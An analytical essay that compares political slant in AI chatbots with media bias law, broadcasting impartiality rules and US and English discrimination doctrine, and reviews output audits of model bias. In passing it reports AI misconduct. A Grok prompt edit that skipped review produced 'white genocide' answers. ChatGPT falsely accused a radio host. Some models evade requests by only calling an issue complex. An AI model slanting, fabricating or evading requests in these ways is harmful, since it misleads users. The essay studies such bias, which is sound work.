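"Ideology" here means assumptions that a writer shares with so many other people that he doesn't notice them. Hofstetter gives a good example without using McQuail's terms. Black Americans complained that anyone who relied on the local news would think Black people never married or died and did nothing in a city except pay fines and go to jail. Hofstetter thought if this was bias, it belonged to the white population as a whole, since reporters were no worse than white ministers or professors. Raters who all find the pro-tenant answer a little better argued are in a similar position.

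Gemini's false historical images could fill the empty cell, since Google didn't want them and users could see at once that something was wrong.

A company that finds a slant and leaves it in place (E) is harder to classify in McQuail's grid. Its slant starts out as ideology and stays in that cell after the company learns of it, because the slant is still hidden from users and the company still didn't set out to produce it. The grid doesn't account for what a publisher learns later, so it groups this company with those that don't know about their slant. Planted web pages (F) need two entries, because the people who plant them are producing propaganda and the company that passes them on may be doing so unwittingly.

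"Open" is also ambiguous for a chatbot, because each answer can be open about its position while the slant of the whole system stays hidden. Anyone who reads one of the 70 answers in favour of rent control can tell which side it takes, but they can't see that most of the other answers take the same side. This hardly matters with a newspaper editorial, since every reader gets the same page.

### Readers, owners and 433 newspapers

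A newspaper may lean the same way year after year because of its owner's agenda or because its readers want it to. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, name owners' agendas as one source of bias and call audience demand a major driver. Many people prefer news that confirms what they already think, and a paper that supplies it will sell.

The best-known test of these two explanations is *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. They searched the record of what members of the US Congress said in 2005 for phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro kept 1,000 such phrases and counted them in 433 daily newspapers. They defined a newspaper's slant, roughly, as the politics of the member of Congress whose phrasing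 was most like the newspaper's own. Rozado's comparison of chatbots' wording with congressional speech uses the same idea.

Gentzkow and Shapiro then used circulation figures and political donations by postal district, and found that papers sold better where readers shared their slant. From this, they estimated the most profitable slant for each paper, and found that the papers' actual slant was close to it on average. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant between papers, and the owner's identity for far less.

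The design works because American newspaper chains own papers in both conservative and liberal towns. If owners imposed their own politics, a chain's papers should all sound alike, and mostly they don't. So a steady slant doesn't have to come from an owner's plan. A paper can lean right for 30 years under three owners because its town leans right.

That lesson has limits. Twenty per cent leaves most of the variation unexplained, though some of that will be noise in the phrase counts. A weak effect across 433 papers also doesn't rule out slant imposed by a particular owner. A publisher who tells his editors to match the town's politics intends the slant, even if his only motive is profit. Another publisher might just promote whichever stories sell, without ever thinking about politics, and his paper could use exactly the same phrases.

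Phrase counts may also miss some slant. *Does media ownership affect media stands* describes J. H. Snider's 1999 paper "The Paradox of News Bias", which argues that broadcasters have a strong incentive to slant the news in ways that neither the public nor scholars can verify or even detect. Snider thought they had ample means to do this on information policy. If he is right, an owner's influence might be weak in most news but strong on a few subjects, where a study of 1,000 phrases would hardly detect it.

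The study would be hard to repeat for AI. A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, and each offers much the same model everywhere, so there are no chains with outlets in different towns to compare. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the small shift towards the user's own party that the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT, because the owner stays the same while the audience varies.

### One edit and three standards

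In October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* programme showed Donald Trump speaking to supporters on 6 January 2021, the day a crowd stormed the Capitol. Viewers saw him say that they would walk to the Capitol, that he would be there with them, and that "we fight like hell". These were his words, but the BBC had joined passages he spoke more than 50 minutes apart and left out his call for the crowd to make their voices heard peacefully.

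The edit became a scandal in November 2025, after the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. The BBC's director-general and head of news resigned. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, apologised for an error of judgement and accepted that the edit had given the impression of a direct call for violence. He said it was meant to convey how Trump's supporters had received the speech.

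If that explanation is true, the BBC misled its audience unintentionally. Whether it broke any rules depends on whose rules apply.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, has had a policy against news distortion since the late 1960s. A complainant must show that the broadcaster deliberately distorted the news about a significant event, not just an incidental detail. The evidence must come from outside the broadcast, such as an instruction from management, testimony from somebody who witnessed the distortion, or proof of a bribe. The station's licence is generally at risk only if the distortion can also be linked to its owners or managers. Honest mistakes and expressions of opinion are not violations.

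The requirement for outside evidence protects broadcasters from officials who dislike their coverage and infer bad faith from it. It also makes the policy very hard to enforce, and the FCC has rarely found a violation. If Snider is right about broadcasters' incentives, the few who get caught will mainly be those who carelessly put their intentions in writing.

On what is publicly known, the *Panorama* edit would probably not qualify under the FCC's policy. A recording of the full speech proves that somebody deliberately cut it, but an editor can mean to shorten a speech without meaning to change what it says. A message asking for a version in which Trump orders the riot would prove that intent, but Shah's account suggests the editor didn't have it. The policy doesn't apply to the BBC in any case, because the BBC holds no US broadcast licence, although the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote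 to it about the edit.

Carr used the news distortion policy more in 2025 than its record would have suggested. In January he revived a complaint that the FCC had dismissed days earlier about CBS's *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. CBS had aired different parts of her reply to one question on two programmes. The FCC demanded the unedited footage and transcript, which showed that both clips came from the same longer answer. In September Carr invoked news distortion over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. In November former FCC chairs and commissioners from both parties petitioned for the policy's repeal, and Carr publicly rejected the idea.

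This record suggests that an intent requirement doesn't keep regulators out of newsrooms. The requirement makes a violation hard to prove, but it also gives officials a reason to ask for the raw footage, where the proof would be. An investigation can put pressure on a broadcaster even if it finds nothing.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official who sues for defamation over criticism of his official conduct must prove "actual malice". This means showing, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, ill will is irrelevant. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures, and in 1968 it explained that recklessness here means having serious doubts about the truth and publishing anyway. Carelessness isn't enough, but a publisher who deliberately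 avoids finding out the truth can lose, as one newspaper did in 1989. Similar reasoning might apply to a manager who avoids seeing the results of a bias test on an AI system.

The Fox News case shows how separate legal malice is from motive. According to Menzner and Leidner, the network lost viewers after it confirmed Joe Biden's victory in 2020, then gave in to what its audience wanted to hear and spread falsehoods about voting machines. Dominion, which makes the machines, sued, and its lawyers obtained messages in which Fox hosts and executives privately doubted the claims. Fox settled in 2023 for $787.5 million. The danger for Fox came from this evidence of what its people had believed, rather than from its wish to keep an audience, which is not malice in the legal sense.

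Trump sued the BBC in a Florida federal court in December 2025. In the closest precedent on the facts, a 1991 case, a psychoanalyst accused a journalist of inventing quotations. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words doesn't amount to knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. Splicing a speech seems to raise the same question. Trump would therefore have to show that the edit changed the meaning and that the people responsible knew it did or seriously suspected so. Shah's apology helps him show the first. The BBC says it cut the clip to shorten a long speech and did not mean to mislead.

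Defamation law would rarely apply to political slant, because it requires a false statement of fact about somebody. A chatbot that makes three accurate points for rent control and none against it has defamed nobody, even if its owner ordered it to answer that way.

British broadcasting rules apply to what was broadcast, whatever the broadcaster intended. Ofcom, the UK regulator, requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy" and present it with "due impartiality". A similar duty of impartiality covers other programmes about political controversy, and factual programmes must not materially mislead their audience. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and type of programme, so the rules don't require equal time for every view.

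Intent matters later, when Ofcom sets a penalty. It considers whether the broadcaster acted intentionally or recklessly, and whether senior managers knew or should have known about the breach. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between whether an act is wrong and how much someone is to blame for it.

Judged in this way, the *Panorama* edit would probably fail, because the BBC's chair has conceded that it gave a false impression on a point that mattered. The editors' good intentions would affect only the penalty. The BBC's later conduct would affect the penalty too. Its standards committee discussed the edit in the first half of 2025, months before the leak, but the BBC made no public correction. By that summer, the BBC was tolerating the edit, whether or not it was originally meant to mislead in October 2024. The chair later said that the BBC should have taken more formal action.

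A television channel that behaved like the rent-control chatbots would breach the British rules whether its slant came from a secret order, the raters' habits or web text. It would also breach them if it had published its editorial stance, because Ofcom's rules forbid a broadcaster to express its own views on political controversies. Disclosure is therefore no defence for a broadcaster, although it did much to excuse the open advocate on moral grounds. British newspapers, by contrast, may campaign for whatever they like.

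Other countries have also judged broadcasters by their content. The *Media and Society* slides cite Japan's broadcasting law of 1950, which requires broadcasters to be politically impartial and to present controversial issues from as many angles as possible. American broadcasters had a similar duty under the FCC's fairness doctrine of 1949, which the agency abandoned in the 1980s.

The weakness of such rules is that somebody has to decide what is impartial, and audience opinion is little help. In a 2018 survey that Menzner and Leidner cite, 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Half of the right-wing respondents saw a left-wing bias, and 41% of the left-wing ones saw a right-wing bias. When Margaret Thatcher died, the BBC received 268 complaints that its coverage favoured her and 227 that it was against her. Complaints from both sides don't prove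 that the coverage was impartial, so somebody still has to assess the programmes themselves.

### An editor nobody can name

All three standards assume that somebody decided to publish the item being judged. A newspaper article has an editor and usually a byline, and readers can find out who owns the paper. Readers can also find out who owns a chatbot, but its answers have no editor or byline, and usually only one person reads each answer.

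The lack of an author matters most when a plaintiff must show actual malice. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on several grounds, including that he had not shown actual malice. The court held that OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes made mistakes fell far short of what the law requires. By that reasoning, a company is safest when nobody there has seen the false statement, which is nearly always the case with a chatbot. That might change if the chatbot keeps repeating a particular falsehood after someone has reported it, because the company then knows about that statement.

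Deliberate distortion can be easier to prove in a chatbot than in a newsroom. A newsroom's slant may come from many small decisions that nobody wrote down. A company that wants to slant a chatbot has to do it through something like a system prompt, rating guidelines or a choice of training examples, and most of these leave a record. Grok's "white genocide" answers came from a line of text that xAI could find and date to the minute. This is the kind of outside evidence the FCC asks for and seldom gets, but the company usually holds it.

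Due impartiality looks like the easiest standard to transfer to AI systems because it doesn't depend on the broadcaster's state of mind, but applying it requires a programme that the regulator can review. Ofcom can watch the same hour of television that the complainant saw. A chatbot user who complains can produce a screenshot, but the company can truthfully reply that the next person to ask got a different answer. Hofstetter advises viewers to be wary of a report that doesn't fit with most other stories. Chatbot users can't easily follow that advice because they don't see the answers other people get. They may not be looking for bias in their own answers either. In a 2020 Gallup survey, also cited by Menzner and Leidner, 69% of people worried about bias in the news others were getting, and only 29% worried about bias in their own.

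Ofcom allows a broadcaster to achieve impartiality on most political subjects over a series of programmes, provided that it normally makes the link between them clear on air. A viewer who sees Monday's programme then knows that the other side is coming on Tuesday. Suppose a chatbot had one conversation with each of 100 voters, and argued for rent control in 50 of them and against it in the other 50. An audit of all 100 conversations would find no slant, but each voter would have heard only one side, without being told that the chatbot had argued the other side to other people.

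## How does discrimination law treat intended and unintended disadvantage?

The FCC looks for a broadcaster's intent, while Ofcom looks at what viewers saw. American discrimination law uses both approaches, under separate doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and anyone who alleges it must prove discriminatory intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the disadvantage.

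Both doctrines mainly cover decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and lending, so most political slant in chatbots falls outside them. But judges have spent more than 50 years working out what an unequal result proves when they can't directly observe the intent of the person who produced it.

### Effects without intent

The US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company had openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments. This segregation became illegal on 2 July 1965, when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, took effect. On the same day, the company began to require two aptitude tests, in addition to a high-school diploma, from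 new employees for jobs outside Labor. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

Although the timing looks suspicious, the lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding but still ruled against the company. White employees without diplomas, who had joined before the requirement, were doing the same jobs well and winning promotions. Nobody had properly studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance. The Court held that good intent "does not redeem" requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and don't measure ability to do the job. The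 employer has to show that its requirements are related to the job, and a vice-president's opinion that they would improve the workforce was not enough.

*Griggs* left open how large a gap has to be. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's rate is 67% of the men's (0.40 ÷ 0.60), which is below 80%, so the agencies would generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

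The ratio doesn't account for sample size. If the employer had interviewed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be a comfortable 0.97, but chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 250 tries. The ratio also depends on whether you count successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 92% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, but the second group fails four times as often.

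A gap only starts the argument. Under the version of the doctrine that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, a case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes the gap.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

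If the employer in the example had used a lifting test for warehouse work and proved that people who fail it can't do the job, the 0.67 ratio would be lawful. A rejected woman could still win if she identified another test that predicted performance just as well, such as one with lighter boxes, and the employer refused to switch to it.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Unequal effects are harder to challenge under the Constitution than under Title VII, which is a statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered a test of verbal skill for police recruits in Washington, DC. Black applicants failed it four times as often as white ones. An appeals court had applied the approach from *Griggs* and held that this disparity was enough to establish a violation unless the police could show that the test measured job performance. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that official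 action violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. An unequal effect is "not irrelevant", but it isn't sufficient on its own. The police had also actively recruited Black officers, who made up 44% of new recruits.

*Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) then set out possible sources of evidence of purpose. A developer wanted to build racially integrated, lower-income housing in a Chicago suburb, and the village refused to rezone the land. The challengers had to show only that race was one motivating factor in the refusal, not that it was the sole or main one.

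| Kind of evidence | What the Court found in Arlington Heights |
|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing |
| Historical background | The land's single-family zoning dated from 1959 |
| Sequence of events | No sudden change when the village learned of the project |
| Departures from usual procedure or criteria | The normal process, with two extra hearings |
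| Statements, minutes and reports | Almost entirely about zoning |

The village won. The Court did not claim that its list was complete, but most of the items apply readily to a company. For example, the Grok edit of May 2025 skipped xAI's review process, which was a departure from the company's usual procedure.

The hardest case is when officials know exactly how their policy will affect a group but adopt it for another reason. Massachusetts gave military veterans who passed its civil-service exam lifelong priority over all other candidates, regardless of score. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney sued after losing out to veterans with lower scores. A lower-court judge thought the effect on women was as inevitable as a coin's heads side facing down when tails is up, and asked how anyone could call it unintended.

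In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court agreed that legislators must have foreseen the law's effect but held that foresight wasn't enough to show a discriminatory purpose. Such a purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group. In the Model Penal Code's terms, a constitutional discrimination claim requires proof of purpose, and proof of knowledge is not enough.

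The Court added that an effect this inevitable can support a strong inference that it was intended. But it called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and here a neutral explanation was available. The law rewarded veterans, and it disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as nearly 3 million women. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and would have made the state prove that sex played no part. He noted that most other states helped veterans in milder ways, such as extra points. Until 1971 Massachusetts had also exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, and in practice these were mostly low-grade clerical jobs. To Marshall, this showed that legislators had understood the effect and softened it only for jobs they already thought of as women's.

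By analogy, a company that finds a lean in its chatbot and keeps it because fixing it would be expensive is acting in spite of the lean. History E would therefore pass the test in *Feeney*, however long the company had known about the lean. But the Court's test covers reaffirming a policy as well as selecting one, so a company that keeps an accidental lean because it has come to like it would fail.

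English law, by contrast, can find direct discrimination, roughly its counterpart of disparate treatment, even where nobody intended to discriminate. Eastleigh council let pensioners swim free at a time when women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. Mr James, in his early sixties, had to pay, while his wife, the same age, got in free. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct discrimination. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the case established that intention, motive, reason and purpose are all irrelevant, and that the crucial question is whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

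The English result depended on the rule matching sex exactly. Pension age itself differed for men and women, whereas Massachusetts had some female veterans and many men who weren't veterans. An English court would probably have treated the veterans' law as indirect discrimination, which a defendant can justify. An AI example closer to *James* would be a developer telling its model to give shorter answers to anyone who arrives from a website that only one party's members can join. If the law protected party membership, the developer's wanting only to save money would be no defence.

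### Twenty-nine standard deviations

Statistics can sometimes establish intent even under the stricter constitutional rule. Rodrigo Partida, convicted of burglary in Texas, argued that Hidalgo County had kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries, which decide whether to charge people with crimes. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, but 39% of the 870 people it had summoned as possible grand jurors over 11 years had Spanish surnames.

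In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court compared this with what a random draw would produce:

- Expected number: 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688
- Standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation: √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12
- Gap: (688 − 339) ÷ 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

Social scientists begin to doubt that a gap is due to chance when it reaches two or three standard deviations. The Court put the probability of a gap of 29 standard deviations arising by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

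Ruling out chance doesn't prove that anybody discriminated. Grand jurors had to be literate, for example, and fewer Mexican Americans had been to school. The Court found that Mexican Americans still made up 65% of people over 25 with some schooling, and that the odds of so large a shortfall arising by chance were still less than 1 in 10⁵⁰, but it preferred not to rest its decision on that figure. It gave more weight to how the county picked names. Jury commissioners chose people they considered suitable, and they could tell from a surname who was likely to be Mexican American.

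Together, the numbers and the method created a presumption of intentional discrimination, and the state then had to explain the gap. It never called the commissioners to testify, although only they could have explained their choices, and it lost. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican American, but the court's majority refused to assume that people never discriminate against their own group, over the dissenters' objections.

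The method needs a reasonable amount of data. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that one year's jury figures were too few to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, so it considered seven years together.

The same arithmetic works for the rent-control chatbot. If an even split is the right standard, 70 answers out of 100 are (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4 standard deviations from what we would expect. But this is much weaker evidence of intent than the Texas figures were. Once chance and schooling were ruled out in Hidalgo County, the most likely explanation was that commissioners had passed over people with Spanish surnames. A chatbot's lean could still come from web text, raters, training for something else or a secret order, even after chance is ruled out. More data doesn't help distinguish between these causes. If 10,000 answers split 70–30,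 the gap is 40 standard deviations, larger than in Texas, but the evidence of intent is no better than before.

Shifting the burden of explanation applies better to AI, because a developer, like the state of Texas, has access to the people and records that could explain the result, and an outsider doesn't.

### Should anyone be liable for effects alone?

One argument for impact liability is that motives are easy to hide. An employer with bad intent could have behaved exactly as Duke Power did. The workers could win under impact liability without having to settle whether the company had bad intent.

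Neutral rules can also preserve old disadvantages. Black workers in North Carolina had received an inferior education in segregated schools, so the diploma requirement disadvantaged them again at the power station, regardless of what the managers thought about race. Deborah Hellman objects to this kind of compounded injustice.

Machine learning makes both arguments stronger, as Peters (2022) explains in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, drawing on a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. A hiring model learns from old applications that people have labelled as suitable or unsuitable. If employers tended to mark down graduates of historically Black colleges, the model will learn to do the same, even if no employer stated such a rule. Deleting race from the data may not help, because a postcode can stand in for it. A court that looks for intent may therefore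 find that nobody intended the disadvantage.

Barocas and Selbst were not confident that disparate impact law would solve the problem. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts performance, and these models are designed to find predictive patterns. If managers' performance ratings are biased, a model can predict them accurately and still be unfair.

The oldest argument against impact liability is that employers will protect themselves by hiring to match each group's share of the population. Some senators worried in 1964 that Title VII would force companies to hire unqualified people. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court tried to address this worry by saying that preference for any group, minority or majority, was still illegal. But an employer trying to avoid impact liability can commit disparate treatment. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion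 exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates had done well enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city had acted on the basis of race. Fear of an impact lawsuit could justify the decision only if the city had strong evidence that it would have lost.

Developers can feel similar pressure without a lawsuit. Google tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people, and it generated images of Black Nazi soldiers.

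Opponents also think it unfair to hold a company liable when nobody there did anything blameworthy. Title VII's remedies partly address this objection. Workers can recover compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, while a successful impact claim usually leads to changes in the practice, back pay or a job. British broadcasting rules are much the same in that effect determines whether there was a breach, while intent influences the penalty.

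### The American retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. A president can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring these cases themselves.

In December 2025 the Justice Department went further and removed the impact standard from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private citizens from suing over unequal effects under Title VI, so enforcement had depended on agencies such as the Justice Department.

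Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, reflects a similar preference. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. It also provides that a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to show that intent, so Duke Power would have won under a rule like this.

A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including the unintended kind, in areas such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring, but the state later backed away from it. xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) then moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended unequal effects and by exempting discrimination designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

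The argument about the exemption is stronger, because letting companies use race openly for an approved purpose looks like a racial classification, which is presumptively invalid under *Feeney* whatever the motive. The argument about unintended effects is harder to accept. *Washington v. Davis* held that the Constitution does not itself prohibit unequal effects, but it did not bar legislators from prohibiting them, and Title VII has done so for decades. The department's best reply would be that a company can even out effects only by paying attention to race, which is why New Haven lost in court.

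Colorado replaced the law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Instead, the state's existing anti-discrimination laws apply to automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Impact liability therefore remains wherever those laws provide for it. Companies must tell people when they use such a system. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company must explain the system's role and offer a human review.

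Enforcement of the new law still depends partly on mental state. If a violation is neither knowing nor repeated, the attorney general must generally give the company a chance to fix it before taking action. Developers and the companies that use their systems share liability according to their relative fault.

### A claim without a culprit

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how the older federal law applies to AI. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

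Mobley couldn't see how the software worked, and he had little chance of proving that anyone at Workday wanted to exclude people like him. In 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claim about effects continue. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, the case would probably have ended there. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Sunil (2026) reported in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* that the case now includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. None of these rulings decides whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

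### When the trait is a political opinion

If Mobley had complained that the software rejected him for his politics, he might have had no case. Peters notes that private employers in some US states can legally reject applicants for their political beliefs, and that British government guidance does not treat dismissal over political beliefs as automatically unfair. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists political opinion as a protected ground alongside race and sex, but it mainly binds governments and EU institutions.

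Peters argues that social norms against political bias are also weaker than those against racism and sexism, which makes political bias more likely to get into AI systems and harder to spot. In one experiment he cites, Americans chose between a Democratic and a Republican student for a scholarship. Most picked the student from their own party even when the other had better grades. People with the same bias may label training data. Applicants can't reliably protect themselves by not mentioning their politics, because one algorithm shown photographs of a liberal and a conservative could tell which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

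Most of this evidence is about human bias, and Peters's examples of politically biased hiring and scholarship algorithms are hypothetical, so his claim is a well-supported prediction rather than a finding. The prediction fits history C well, because raters who felt no shame about favouring tenants would have had little reason to check themselves.

Disparate impact law could still cover some political bias indirectly. Suppose a screening system rejects everyone who has volunteered for one party, and 60 of 100 Black applicants have done so but only 30 of 100 white applicants. The pass rates are 40% and 70%, a ratio of 0.57. The employer would have to justify the practice like any other with a racial effect.

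But Peters sets aside systems that filter or personalise political content and concentrates on decisions about people. A chatbot answer that favours rent control doesn't deny anyone a job or a flat, and a landlord who reads it can ignore it. In the United States, the First Amendment also restricts what the government can do about one-sided speech, though it is unsettled how far it protects a chatbot's answers.

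Disclosure also works differently for speech than for decisions about people. An employer who advertises that he won't hire women has supplied evidence against himself, while a company that publishes its editorial stance has told its readers what slant to expect. Applying discrimination law unchanged to slant would therefore treat the company in history B most harshly, even though its conduct is the easiest to defend morally.

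The analogy is closest when a system refuses to help, because an auditor can then treat the compliance rate much like a selection rate and apply the four-fifths calculation with little adjustment. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance rates were 18% for claims critical of China and 96% for benign claims, a ratio of 0.19.

### An impact test for slant

An auditor could borrow the three steps of an impact case to judge a slant without knowing where it came from, with accuracy taking the place of business necessity:

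1. The auditor shows a gap. The rent-control chatbot argued against the measure in 30 answers and for it in 70, a ratio of 0.43.
2. The developer shows that accuracy explains the gap.
3. The auditor can still object by identifying a version that is equally accurate and less slanted, if the developer refuses to adopt it.

The developer's defence that its answers are accurate is essential, because some questions should get lopsided answers, but it covers only the factual parts of an answer and not a preference between values. A chatbot should disagree every time a user claims that vaccines cause autism. Similarly, good evidence that rent control reduces construction would justify mentioning that risk often. It wouldn't justify a verdict on how much a tenant's security should count against an owner's freedom, because no fact could make that verdict accurate.

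The defence should also require more than a general belief. A developer who says that its chatbot leans left because the facts support left-leaning answers is in the same position as Duke Power's vice-president until somebody checks the particular claims. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in reward models trained for truthfulness, but this doesn't show that the facts explain the lean, since it may come from the datasets.

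Suppose the company in history D shows that 92% of its chatbot's factual claims about rent control are correct. An auditor then finds that a version trained on more balanced examples is equally accurate but favours the measure in 54 answers out of 100 instead of 70, which raises the ratio to 46 ÷ 54 = 0.85. The company should switch, because the original lean did not improve accuracy. If only 85% of the new version's claims were correct, the company would have a good reason to keep the old one.

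The test begins without considering what the company knew, but knowledge matters at the last step, because a company can refuse a better version only after someone has shown it one. If it refuses, it is tolerating a slant that it could have corrected without losing accuracy.

Critics of impact liability warn that employers will even out their hiring numbers to protect themselves, and the main danger with chatbots is the same. A developer that worries about the gap, and doubts that anyone will accept its evidence of accuracy, could protect itself by making its chatbot split every question 50–50, even when the evidence heavily favors one side. Employers can at least defend a hiring test with sales figures or error rates. In politics, somebody would have to decide which claims are accurate, and if a government agency did it, officials would be ruling on their own opponents' arguments.

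## What can tests of outputs show about intent?

An impact test for slant begins with an auditor showing a gap. Auditors usually look for one with an output audit, which judges a system only by its answers to chosen questions, without access to its internals or its developer's records. Auditors differ in how they pick the questions, collect the answers and decide which way each answer leans, and they don't always agree about the same chatbot.

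### Who does the scoring

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

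This method measures slant against the public's sense of balance. Hall concedes that people may find an inaccurate answer neutral and an accurate one slanted. The study also bears on tolerated slant. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, people saw less bias in the answers and were more inclined to trust them. A company that has measured a lean on questions like these therefore can't easily claim that nothing could be done about it.

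OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Its GPT-5 thinking model scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst of the older models averaged 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

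OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of opposing requests covering 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both sides got equally good help. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The score doesn't show which side got better help, so a model that gives Democrats better help and one that gives Republicans better help could both get 66%.

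Hall objects to companies grading themselves, and reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Anthropic's grader didn't obviously favour its own family, since it ranked two competitors' models highest. A second grader, GPT-5, agreed with it on 92% of the pairs they both judged, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But if most models share a lean, two of them can agree and both miss it.

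The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer sounded helpful but only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the worst score.

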